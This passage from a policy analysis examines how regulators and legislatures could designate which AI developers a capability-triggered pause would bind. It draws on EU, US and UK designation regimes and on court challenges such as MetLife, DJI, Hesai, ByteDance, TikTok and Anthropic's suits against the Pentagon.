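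The Commission does not appear to have designated any model on its own initiative. Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP don't need a designation, because the presumption already covers them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, only gained the power to enforce the rules on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Nobody yet knows how long a contested designation would take.

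Designation under the Act brings duties such as testing, risk reduction and incident reporting, but it doesn't stop a company's work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) comes closer with a separate power, which lets the European Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, where there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety. The Commission must first find, at least on the face of the evidence, that the developer has infringed the Act. A rival that had followed every rule would therefore not be open to such an order merely because its model was as capable as the one that crossed the threshold. Keeping a model off the market also wouldn't prevent the developer from using it for its own research.

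### Insurers and banks

The US Financial Stability Oversight Council is a board of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. Since 2010 it has been able to designate a nonbank financial company, such as an insurer, for supervision by the Federal Reserve if the company's distress or activities could threaten US financial stability. The Dodd-Frank Act lists ten considerations, including debt, size and links to other firms, and lets the council consider any other risk-related factor it thinks appropriate. A designation needs the votes of two thirds of the members, including the Treasury Secretary.

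Once the council proposes a designation, the company has 30 days to request a hearing. The council must hold the hearing within 30 days of the request and decide within another 60, so a contested case can take 120 days. The council has designated four companies.

| Company | Proposal | Designation | Days between | End of designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | June 3, 2013 | July 8, 2013 | 35 | Council removed it in September 2017 |
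| GE Capital | June 3, 2013 | July 8, 2013 | 35 | Council removed it in June 2016 |
| Prudential Financial | June 3, 2013 | September 19, 2013 | 108 | Council removed it in October 2018 |
| MetLife | September 4, 2014 | December 18, 2014 | 105 | A federal court struck it down in March 2016 |

AIG and GE Capital didn't ask for hearings, which explains their short times. The figures leave out the studies that came before each proposal. The council told MetLife in July 2013 that the company had reached the last stage of review, but didn't propose designating it until almost 14 months later.

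GE Capital cut its assets by more than half and relied less on short-term borrowing, and the council agreed that it no longer met the standard for designation. An AI developer could similarly try to end its designation by removing the dangerous capability from its model, but the regulator would need a reliable way to check that the capability was gone.

The statutory criteria have stayed the same since 2010, but the council has twice changed its guidance on how to apply them, which makes it harder for a company to predict whether it could be designated. In 2019 the council decided to address risky activities across the industry first. It would designate a company only if the expected benefits justified the costs, and only after considering how likely the company was to get into financial trouble. New guidance in November 2023 dropped those conditions but kept a two-stage review, in which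 a company gets at least 60 days' notice before the council votes on whether to begin the second, more detailed stage. The council may change the guidance again, since appointees of President Trump now lead it.

Dodd-Frank also has an emergency route, which is closer to what a trigger would require. The council can skip the advance notice and hearing, by the same two-thirds vote, when that is needed to prevent or reduce a threat to financial stability. It must inform the company within 24 hours. The company then has 10 days to request a hearing, the council has 15 days to hold it, and the council must make a final decision within another 30 days. The company is already under supervision during this process, which takes at most 55 days. None of the four designations used this route, so its deadlines are untested.

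#### The yearly list of important banks

International regulators choose the world's most important banks by a more mechanical method. Each November the Financial Stability Board, a body of national financial authorities, publishes a list based on scores that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision devised. The score covers five categories: size, links with other financial institutions, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and business across borders. In each category, a bank's result is its share of the total for a sample of large banks. The overall score is:

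score = 10,000 × average of the five shares

A bank with shares of 1.5%, 2%, 0.5%, 1% and 1.5% has an average share of 1.3% and a score of 130, which is the cutoff. Banks with higher scores must hold more capital, up to an extra 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets. National supervisors can use their judgment to add a bank below the cutoff. The lists for 2024 and 2025 each named 29 banks.

A regulator could score AI developers every quarter by the same method, using their largest training runs, total research computing and results on dangerous-capability tests. The list of developers to be bound would then be ready before any of them crossed the threshold. But a score based on a developer's share of the total would fall whenever its rivals grew, which is also the flaw in a band tied to the largest run. Using absolute test results would avoid this.

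The bank list is also slow. It relies on data from the end of the previous year, and a higher capital requirement takes effect about 14 months after publication. Some banks shrink certain activities shortly before the reporting date to lower their scores, and in 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead of year-end figures. An AI developer could do the same by postponing a large training run until just after the reporting date.

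### Large online platforms

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets competition rules for "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and consumers. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has had at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU revenue for three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. The company must also run a core service, such as a search engine or an app store, that has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years.

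A company has two months to notify the Commission that it has passed the tests. The Commission then has 45 working days to designate it, and the new gatekeeper has six months to comply. In September 2023 the Commission designated six companies for 22 services.

Microsoft's search engine, browser and advertising service met the size tests, as did Apple's iMessage, but the companies argued in rebuttal that businesses didn't depend on these services to reach customers. The Commission investigated for about five months and agreed. The iPad's operating system had too few users to meet the test, but the Commission designated it after nearly eight months because so many businesses relied on it. The procedure therefore corrected errors in both directions, but each correction took more than 90 days.

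The two EU laws treat a company differently while it disputes whether the rules apply to it. iMessage and the Microsoft services had passed the size tests, but the Commission did not apply the gatekeeper rules to them during its five-month investigation. Under the AI Act, a model above 10^25 FLOP stays covered unless the Commission accepts the developer's arguments. After a trigger, the AI Act's approach would be safer for a short restriction, because a rival that obtained a five-month investigation just by raising a plausible argument would escape the restriction completely. For a long restriction, the approach would be unfair unless the regulator had a deadline for responding to the developer's arguments.

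In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority can give a company "strategic market status" only if it has more than £25 billion in worldwide revenue or £1 billion in UK revenue. Passing that test creates no presumption that the company should be designated. The authority must still investigate whether it has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. An investigation may last nine months, or up to twelve for special reasons, and a designation lasts five years. The first two investigations took about nine months each and ended in October 2025. Google was designated for general search, and Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. The authority sets specific conduct requirements after designation and consults on each one separately.

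A British designation covers a particular digital activity, so Google's designation for search included AI-written answers in search results but not its Gemini assistant. A trigger-based rule could likewise designate a developer for one danger at a time. A restriction triggered by a biology danger would then bind Company B without making it subject to every later restriction on hacking or automated research.

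### The White House accord

The US government has a list of AI companies that have promised to control their most advanced models, but it did not choose them by any published test. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models: internal monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

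The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company. The accord appears to set no compute, revenue or capability line for "frontier", so in practice a company is covered if one of its leaders signed. Oddly, this covers Nvidia, which is best known for making chips, but not Microsoft or Amazon, which both train large models of their own. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos did attend the lunch where the chief executives agreed the text.

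Mascellino lists Musk's company as xAI, while later accounts call it SpaceX or SpaceXAI. This inconsistency hardly matters in a voluntary pledge, but a binding designation would have to name a legal entity and its affiliates. Otherwise, the company could dispute which of its businesses the order covered.

Until December the accord had no timetable. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six have now agreed that by December 31 they will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a schedule for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. These dates are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

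The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has a separate deadline. It adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until about February 12, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its members discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force has warned "all SI companies" that it will not tolerate late reporting of incidents, and one of its vice chairs is building a system to give early warning of hacks and other problems. That system might alert the government to a dangerous model, but the accord would still give officials no power over the developer's rivals, whether or not they had signed it.

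The task force may leave standards to an industry body. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, predicts this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He compares the arrangement to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US securities firms regulate themselves. FINRA has thousands of members, and its board includes public-interest directors. Nguyen would build the AI body around the six AI companies but add banks, health-care companies, government laboratories and public-interest groups, because nobody will trust six companies to judge themselves.

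Broader membership would improve the standards, but membership is a bad way to decide which companies a restriction binds. While US law requires most securities firms that deal with the public to join their regulatory body, if joining the AI body were optional, a company could avoid a pause by staying out, and the pause would bind the companies that had behaved most responsibly.

### Who may change the criteria

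The power to change a threshold can matter as much as the power to name a company. Under the AI Act, the Commission can amend both the 10^25 threshold and the Annex XIII criteria through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation. The European Parliament or the member states' governments have three months to block an amendment, which they can extend by another three. Amending a threshold is therefore too slow to respond to a trigger, but much quicker than passing a new law. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can adjust how the user and revenue thresholds are calculated, but only legislators can change the thresholds themselves.

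The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds after public notice and comment, but not lower them. An official could use this power to release a single company. In the earlier five-developer example, raising the compute line from 10^26 to 5×10^26 FLOP would free only the third developer, whose largest run used 4×10^26 FLOP. Because a later official could not lower the line again, reversing the change would take an act of Congress.

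The bill's emergency orders contain most of the steps of a designation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that the Secretary of Commerce would give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. The Secretary would state the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it, and would have to lift it once the developer met them. Congress would receive every order, and appeals would go to the federal courts in Washington. These orders would be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so if the bill passed in that form, the Super Intelligence Force could not run a competing system on the same grounds.

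California went further in limiting officials. Legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust SB 53's coverage and instead asked the state's Department of Technology for yearly recommendations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025). The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. If the Legislature acted on them through an ordinary bill during 2027, the new definition would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, a developer six months behind today's leaders could have passed their present level and be working on the next generation of models.

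### Speed against a pause of 60 to 90 days

In the table, the last column compares each procedure with a restriction that begins at the trigger and ends 60 to 90 days later.

| Procedure | Time to a decision | Could it bind a rival in time? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, model above 10^25 FLOP | None; coverage is automatic, with two weeks to give notice | Yes |
| AI Act, designation by the Commission | No deadline; normally at least ten working days for comments | Possibly |
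| US financial council, ordinary route | 35 to 108 days from the proposal, after a longer study | Only if the study is finished and the company doesn't object |
| US financial council, emergency route | Immediate, with up to 55 days for a hearing and final decision | Yes |
| List of important banks | Once a year, with about 14 months before new capital rules apply | Only if already listed |
| Digital Markets Act, above the size tests | Up to about four months, then six months to comply | No |
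| Digital Markets Act, below the size tests | A target of 12 months | No |
| UK strategic market status | Nine to twelve months, with requirements later | No |
| July FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Immediate, for up to 45 days | Yes, one company at a time |

Designation can take months because officials have to gather evidence, hear the company and write a decision that will survive a challenge. Most of that work can be done before a dangerous model appears. A regulator could keep a list of designated developers, update it every quarter, and apply a restriction to the developers on it when a dangerous model appeared. Each developer would already have had its chance to object, so the only question left to dispute would be how close it was to that particular danger.

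The regulator would need an emergency power to add companies to the list, because a new company might appear between updates or a small one might make a sudden advance. The American financial rule is a reasonable pattern to follow. Under it, the regulator acts first, informs the company within 24 hours, holds a hearing within 25 days and makes a final decision within 55 days. But if an AI pause lasted 60 days, a company added by mistake could be bound for nearly all of it before winning its case. A deadline of two or three weeks would be fairer, if the regulator had already arranged access to the company's models.

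Removing a designation has to be as quick as making one. The AI Act's six-month wait and the five-year British term suit rules that last for years. Under a 90-day restriction, Company C should be able to submit evidence on the first day and get an answer within a couple of weeks. If the regulator misses that deadline, Company C should be released from the restriction by default. Releasing Company B by default would be risky because it is close to the danger threshold, so the law could limit the default to developers whose earlier tests showed little of the relevant ability.

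### Favoritism and lobbying

A regulator that can use its judgment to release C and catch B could also use it to punish a company the government dislikes or spare one it likes. AI Futures Project concedes that its proposed risk ceiling has the same weakness. The US financial council made all four of its designations under President Obama and removed two of them under President Trump. This gives the worry some support, but it doesn't prove that politics decided the cases, because AIG had become much smaller by the time its designation was removed, and the council had released GE Capital while Obama was still in office. Still, the pattern shows that a designation may depend on who holds office. Companies can challenge a designation in court.

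Companies can also influence the rules before anyone applies them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thought of the White House accord and circulated the draft, Stan writes, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support for it. Both companies then signed the accord, which has no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". When California's legislators responded to opponents' concerns by removing the Attorney General's power, they also dropped mandatory audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

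Lobbying would be fiercer after a trigger, and some of it would aim to get other developers restricted. Company A, already under restriction, would gain from persuading the regulator to designate B and C, and it would have gathered information about both, some of which might be true and useful. A fixed threshold leaves much less room for this kind of lobbying once the law is in force, though legislators face it when they choose the number.

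Some features of existing systems reduce the danger. The US council needs a two-thirds vote of officials from different agencies, which makes it harder for one official to single out a company. Published criteria and written reasons let outsiders compare cases. A presumption also helps, because the regulator has to explain exceptions instead of choosing every member of the group.

Secrecy makes such checks harder to apply to AI. To dispute a finding that its model is equivalent to A's, B would need to see A's test results, which A regards as trade secrets and the government may regard as a guide to building a weapon. The Commission's July 2026 regulation partly addresses this problem in cases about fines by letting a small number of outside lawyers and technical experts read the unredacted file under strict terms, though the Commission can withhold documents even from them in exceptional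 cases. Anyone reading weapons research would also need a security clearance, and B's experts would have to obtain theirs before the trigger to be useful in a 90-day dispute.

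## How courts have treated designations

A company can ask a court to cancel a regulator's decision to designate it. No law yet restricts AI developers because of a rival's dangerous model, so no court has ruled on such a restriction. But companies have challenged designations under the banking and platform rules described above, as well as their inclusion on the Pentagon's lists of companies it considers security risks.

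Judges in these cases asked whether officials had followed the statute, heard the company's side, given reasons and had some evidence. They rarely decided for themselves whether the company was dangerous, so a company could win without showing that it was harmless. Some companies that won remained designated.

### Reasons and published criteria

The US Financial Stability Oversight Council designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014, and MetLife sued the following month. It complained of "unsupported guesswork" and said the council had fixated on its size, according to Courthouse News. Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled the designation because of two errors, so she did not need to rule on all of MetLife's arguments.

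The court found two errors in the Financial Stability Oversight Council's designation of MetLife. First, the council had departed from its own guidance. In 2012 it had said that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial trouble, but it assumed that MetLife was already in trouble and considered only what would happen next. The guidance also set a high standard for damage to the wider economy, and the council never estimated whether losses from MetLife's failure would reach it. Second, the council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

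MetLife filed its complaint on January 13, 2015, and the court ruled 14 and a half months later, on March 30, 2016, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *MetLife Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. The council appealed, but the two sides ended the case in January 2018 under the Trump administration, so no higher court reviewed Collyer's reasoning.

If an AI regulator published an equivalence margin of 10 points and then bound a rival whose model was 13 points behind, the rival could make an argument like MetLife's. The regulator could change the margin, but it would have to do so openly and explain why. Collyer's point about cost is less certain to carry over, because it depended partly on the wording of the Dodd-Frank Act. Congress could settle the question by stating whether the regulator must consider the cost to a developer.

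The Pentagon's reasons had a different problem in a case brought by DJI, the Chinese drone maker. Each year the Secretary of Defense publishes a list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Listed companies can't sell to the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security, and they lose access to some Energy Department funding. DJI has been on the list since October 2022. It sued in October 2024, and a district court upheld its listing in September 2025.

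In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, both sides agreed that the Pentagon had to find that DJI contributed to China's defense industry. The Pentagon's report had a section on this, but officials had blacked out everything except the heading. The district court upheld the finding using evidence from other parts of the report and arguments from the government's lawyers. On August 14, 2026, Judge Garcia wrote for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that the district court was wrong to do so because a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency itself gave.

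The ruling doesn't prevent a regulator from keeping its reasons secret. Garcia sent the case back so the district judge could read the classified explanation and decide whether DJI's lawyers should see any of it. An AI regulator could probably keep the details of a weapons test from the public in the same way. But it would have to write its explanation before it issued the order, because its lawyers couldn't supply a better one later.

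### How much evidence officials need

The Pentagon had found that DJI was knowingly receiving help from the Chinese government through a program linked to military planning. It relied on a news article reporting that a Chinese planning agency had recognized DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers" and that these centers enjoy subsidies and tax breaks. DJI objected that being eligible for benefits doesn't prove that a company received them, but the court rejected that argument.

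Garcia accepted the Pentagon's inference. US courts usually require only "substantial evidence", meaning evidence a reasonable person could accept as adequate, and will uphold a finding even if they might have reached a different one.

The phone maker Xiaomi won an earlier case in which the evidence was also thin. In January 2021 the Pentagon put Xiaomi on a predecessor of the same list, and an executive order would have barred Americans from buying its shares starting March 15. Xiaomi sued on January 29. The Pentagon relied mainly on the company's investments in 5G and AI and on an award that a Chinese ministry had given its founder. Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended the designation on March 12, and in May the government agreed to drop it.

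The results differ partly because the statutes differ. The 1999 law in Xiaomi's case required ownership, control or affiliation, and Contreras read "affiliation" as something close to control. The current law also covers companies that receive certain kinds of government help, which is much easier to prove. Contreras also doubted that the matter was urgent, since the Pentagon had not used the 1999 power for almost two decades.

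For an AI statute, the definition of the danger could therefore matter more than the standard of evidence. The Chinese model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. That would probably be substantial evidence that it *can* complete such an attack, but much weaker evidence that it can do so *reliably*. In the earlier example with 200 test tasks, a judge might also accept a measured gap of 7 points as adequate evidence that a rival was within a 10-point margin. But if the regulator's own rules required the whole statistical interval to lie inside the margin, a designation based on that gap would depart from those rules, as the regulator's designation of MetLife did.

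DJI also complained that the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which DJI said were in a similar position. Garcia replied that an agency must explain different treatment when it has already taken a position on similar companies, but that it doesn't have to investigate every other company in the world before it lists one.

If a regulator tests Company B and a fourth company, gets similar scores and binds only B, B can demand an explanation. B has a much weaker complaint if the regulator never tested the fourth company. A regulator that wanted to avoid lawsuits would therefore have a reason to test fewer companies, unless the law required it to test all of them.

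### The company's right to respond

Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, won a case about the same list four days after the DJI ruling. The Pentagon listed Hesai in January 2024, and the company sued in May. That October the Pentagon withdrew the listing and immediately issued a new one based on additional evidence, without first showing Hesai that evidence or letting it respond.

In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the court held that designating Hesai without first giving it a chance to respond violated its constitutional right to due process. Before a designation becomes final, the government must normally give the company the unclassified material it plans to use and a chance to respond, at least in writing. The court also rejected the argument that the error was harmless, because it couldn't assume that Hesai's response would have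 made no difference.

The government can delay this process if it shows a specific need. The Pentagon argued that companies with advance notice might hide their links to the Chinese state, for example by moving assets into new firms. Garcia found this too general. Hesai was a publicly traded company that was already on the list, and the Pentagon didn't explain why one more notice would make it hide anything. Garcia contrasted this with a Supreme Court case that let officials seize a yacht without warning because its owner could have sailed it out of reach.

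A dangerous AI model is more like the yacht, because with a day's notice a developer could publish the model's parameters or copy them abroad, and a later order would do little good. But a regulator would have to explain why that was a real risk with the company in question. That would be less convincing for a company that had already given government testers access to the model and had never threatened to release it.

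DJI had also received no notice, but it lost on this point because it chose a different legal argument. A company that challenges an official label must show damage to its reputation and some other legal injury. Hesai pointed out that listed companies automatically lose the right to compete for some federal contracts. DJI argued only that the label had shut it out of its trade, which was implausible because it held most of the world's drone market. An AI developer under a stop order would have an easier case than either company because the order would directly stop it from using its own property.

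Hesai's victory gave it the right to respond, but the company was still on the Pentagon's list more than two years after it sued. The court sent the matter back to the Pentagon but left the 2024 designation in place, citing its practice in earlier national security cases. The Pentagon had in any case listed Hesai again in June 2026.

### Challenges to numerical tests

Companies suing in the EU's courts have mostly challenged designations based on numerical thresholds, and they have mostly lost. In September 2023 the European Commission designated ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. ByteDance met the size thresholds but tried to rebut the presumption that this made it a gatekeeper. It argued that most of its market value came from its business in China, that TikTok was a challenger to larger networks, and that TikTok's users also used rival apps.

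The EU's General Court dismissed ByteDance's case on July 17, 2024, finding that these arguments didn't cast enough doubt on the presumption. The Commission had made some errors, but none that changed the result. The court also rejected ByteDance's complaints about equal treatment and its right to defend itself (General Court of the European Union, *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission*, 2024). ByteDance had sued in November 2023, and the court used a faster procedure at its request (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Bytedance (TikTok)*, 2024), but the case still took eight months. ByteDance then appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

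Zalando, a German online fashion shop, disputed how the Commission had counted its users under the Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and it argued that only visitors who saw the other sellers' goods should count. It estimated their number at about 31 million, based on those sellers' share of its sales. In September 2025, 26 months into the case, the General Court ruled against Zalando. The court held that the Commission could count all 83 million visitors because Zalando couldn't tell which of them had seen other sellers' goods.

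An AI developer could lose a dispute over training compute for the same reason. If it used the same chips for training and for serving customers but kept no separate records, a court might let the regulator count all of the chips' compute as training.

Amazon, which the Commission designated at the same time as Zalando, challenged the threshold itself. It argued that large online shops don't pose the dangers that the Act addresses, and that the 45 million threshold violated its freedom to do business and its right to equal treatment. The General Court rejected these arguments in November 2025, after 28 months. It held that legislators have wide discretion and could reasonably decide that a very large marketplace may expose many people to illegal goods. A court that followed this reasoning would probably accept a rough compute threshold in an EU law, even if it covered some harmless companies.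 Zalando and Amazon said they would appeal.

In June 2026, the General Court cancelled Meta's gatekeeper designation for Marketplace, its classified advertising service, but left the rest of the designation in force, according to Agence Europe's *General Court annuls designation of Meta as gatekeeper only as regards Marketplace* (2026). Meta had argued that Marketplace mainly connects private individuals. The case had lasted two and a half years, and the Commission had already lifted the Marketplace designation in 2025 because too few businesses used the service.

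Apple argued that the European Commission should have treated its app stores for different devices as separate services. In July 2026 the General Court upheld the designation of the App Store and the iPhone's operating system (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Apple’s actions regarding its designation as a gatekeeper*, 2026). The Commission had also classified iMessage as a service the Digital Markets Act could cover, but the court refused to hear Apple's complaints about this. The Commission hadn't designated iMessage, so there was no decision against Apple to cancel.

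### Retaliation and the Anthropic cases

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" in early March 2026. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred its other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

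Hegseth used two laws, which Anthropic's brief (2026) identifies as a defense statute and part of the government's general purchasing law. Challenges under the purchasing law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, while challenges under the defense statute start in a district court. On March 9 Anthropic filed one case in Washington and one in San Francisco, arguing in both that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety.

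In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the designation under the defense statute on March 26 and struck it down in August. By then the government had submitted the official record behind its actions, and *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) describes that record as "slim". Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She also blocked a presidential order that banned Anthropic's products across the government.

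The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25, upholding the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to treat Anthropic as a risk after it refused the Pentagon's terms, and it found no retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer had argued that a dissatisfied customer could stop buying without giving the company a damaging label, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

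The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, but the judges disagreed about the government's motive and how far to trust its explanation. Anthropic won in California, but on September 3 a Pentagon official said that the company was still a designated risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November.

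Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* proposes that courts defer to officials' explanations when they rest on real expertise and look harder when they seem to be a cover. It tries to reconcile two Supreme Court rulings. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court accepted a national security reason for a travel ban despite the president's public remarks about Muslims. A year later, in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, it blocked a citizenship question on the census because the stated reason for it was contrived.

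By that standard, an order binding a rival AI developer would be safest if it were based on test results that government scientists had recorded before any dispute with the company. If a regulator skipped two higher-scoring companies to bind one that had criticized the president, a court would have good reason to suspect retaliation. A relative compute band would give less reason for this suspicion.

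Judges might also defer less to an order to stop training than the D.C. Circuit did to the Pentagon. The Pentagon was deciding whom to buy from, and courts give the military particular freedom to do that. An order to stop training would restrict what a company does with its own computers and money. However, under the July FRONTIER Act these orders would go to the federal courts in Washington, where the September ruling carries the most weight.

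### Naming companies in a statute

Congress could name the bound companies in a law instead of having them designated, as it did with ByteDance and TikTok in April 2024. That law gave ByteDance until January 19, 2025, to sell TikTok's US business. If it didn't sell by then, app stores and hosting companies could no longer distribute the app. The president would have to give public notice and report to Congress before the same restrictions could apply to other foreign-controlled apps.

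TikTok argued that the law violated free speech and unfairly singled it out. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* on January 17, 2025. The Court assumed that free-speech protections applied, then asked whether the law served an important government interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. It held that preventing China from collecting data on 170 million American users was sufficient to justify the law.

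The Supreme Court accepted that Congress could single out TikTok, because of its size and China's power over its owner, without also addressing every other app that collects data. But the Court called its ruling narrow and wrote that a law aimed at any other company would need its own analysis. Naming five AI developers in a statute might therefore require evidence about each one, which would make listing them much less convenient.

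The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, laws that declare a particular person guilty and punish them without a trial. The Supreme Court didn't consider this point in TikTok's case, but the D.C. Circuit had a month earlier. The law clearly singled out TikTok, so the question was whether it imposed a punishment. Courts consider whether the burden resembles past punishments, whether it serves some other legitimate purpose, and whether legislators meant to punish. The D.C. Circuit held that the law was meant to prevent future harm and that ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling TikTok. In 2018 the same court had upheld a law that banned federal agencies from using software by the Russian company Kaspersky Lab, also because its purpose was protective.

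Laws sometimes fail this test. In *United States v. Brown* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime for members of the Communist Party to serve as union officers. The Court held that Congress could bar dangerous people from the job through a general rule but couldn't itself decide which people were dangerous.

A law that stopped five named AI developers from training for 90 days would probably survive if Congress had evidence of the danger and gave each company a way to end the restriction. It would be less likely to survive if the legislators who voted for it had spent months saying that one of the companies deserved to suffer. A law that set a compute threshold would avoid most of this risk and would also cover companies founded after it passed. The ban on bills of attainder limits legislatures, so it doesn't normally stop a regulator from designating companies.

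### Suspending an order during the case

Almost all of these cases lasted far longer than a 90-day restriction would. The table counts time from the day the company sued.

| Case | Ruling on suspension | First full ruling | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetLife | None | Won after 14½ months | Settled |
| Xiaomi | Suspended after 42 days | None; the government gave up | None |
| ByteDance | Refused after 85 days | Lost after 8 months | Appealed |
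| Zalando | None | Lost after 26 months | Said it would appeal |
| Amazon | Partly suspended after 12 weeks; reversed six months later | Lost after 28 months | Said it would appeal |
| Hesai | None | Lost after 14 months | Won after 27 months, but still listed |
| DJI | None | Lost after 11 months | Partly won after 22 months, but still listed |
| Anthropic, San Francisco | Suspended after 17 days | Won after more than 5 months | Government appealed the suspension |
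| Anthropic, Washington | Refused after 30 days | Lost after 200 days | Rehearing requested |

A full ruling would come too late to help a company under a 90-day order, even at the speed of the D.C. Circuit's expedited Anthropic case. A court could change what happens during those 90 days only by suspending the order at the outset.

Suppose a developer sues a week after a 90-day order begins. If the court suspended the order as quickly as Lin did, the developer would avoid the last 66 days of the restriction. If the court took as long as the one in Xiaomi's case, the developer would avoid the last 41 days. If it took about 12 weeks, as the European courts did, the restriction would already have ended. Under one of the July FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional orders, the developer would avoid the last 21 days at Lin's pace and none at the pace of Xiaomi's case.

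US judges consider four things when a company asks them to suspend an order: whether it is likely to win, whether it will suffer harm that a later ruling can't repair, how that harm compares with the harm to others, and the public interest. In 1986 Judge Richard Posner put the main trade-off into a formula. A court should suspend the order if

p × C > (1 − p) × D

where *p* is the probability that the company will win in the end, *C* is the harm to the company if the court wrongly leaves the order in place, and *D* is the harm to the public if the court wrongly suspends it. Judges seldom calculate this explicitly, but it makes clear how much depends on the estimate of danger.

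Suppose an order to stop for 90 days would cost a start-up $30 million, and the feared incident would cause $1 billion of damage. If suspending the order would raise the chance of that incident by one percentage point, *D* is $10 million, and the court should suspend the order if the company has more than a 25% chance of winning. If suspending it would raise the chance by ten points, *D* is $100 million, and the company would need more than a 77% chance of winning. A judge can't easily check which estimate of the added risk is right and will often accept the government's.

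The D.C. Circuit did much the same in April when it refused to suspend Anthropic's designation. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The court called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and gave more weight to the military's needs during a war. A court would probably also give more weight to a warning about biological weapons than to a company's financial losses, at least if the official had produced some evidence about the company's own model.

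European judges also weigh the strength of the case, the harm to the company and the public interest. Suing doesn't automatically suspend a decision. The General Court refused ByteDance's request on February 9, 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *EU General Court ruling rejecting Bytedance (TikTok) application for an interim order*. ByteDance had said it would have to reveal secrets about how it profiles users, but it didn't show that this would cause serious and permanent damage.

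Amazon at first succeeded with a similar argument. The General Court suspended Amazon's duty to publish a register of advertisements because published information cannot be taken back. The Court of Justice reversed the suspension in March 2024. It accepted that Amazon might suffer lasting harm, but it was more concerned that a suspension could delay the law's benefits for years. That concern would carry less weight against suspending a 90-day order, though the court could still refuse a suspension on the ground that the danger was most serious during those 90 days.

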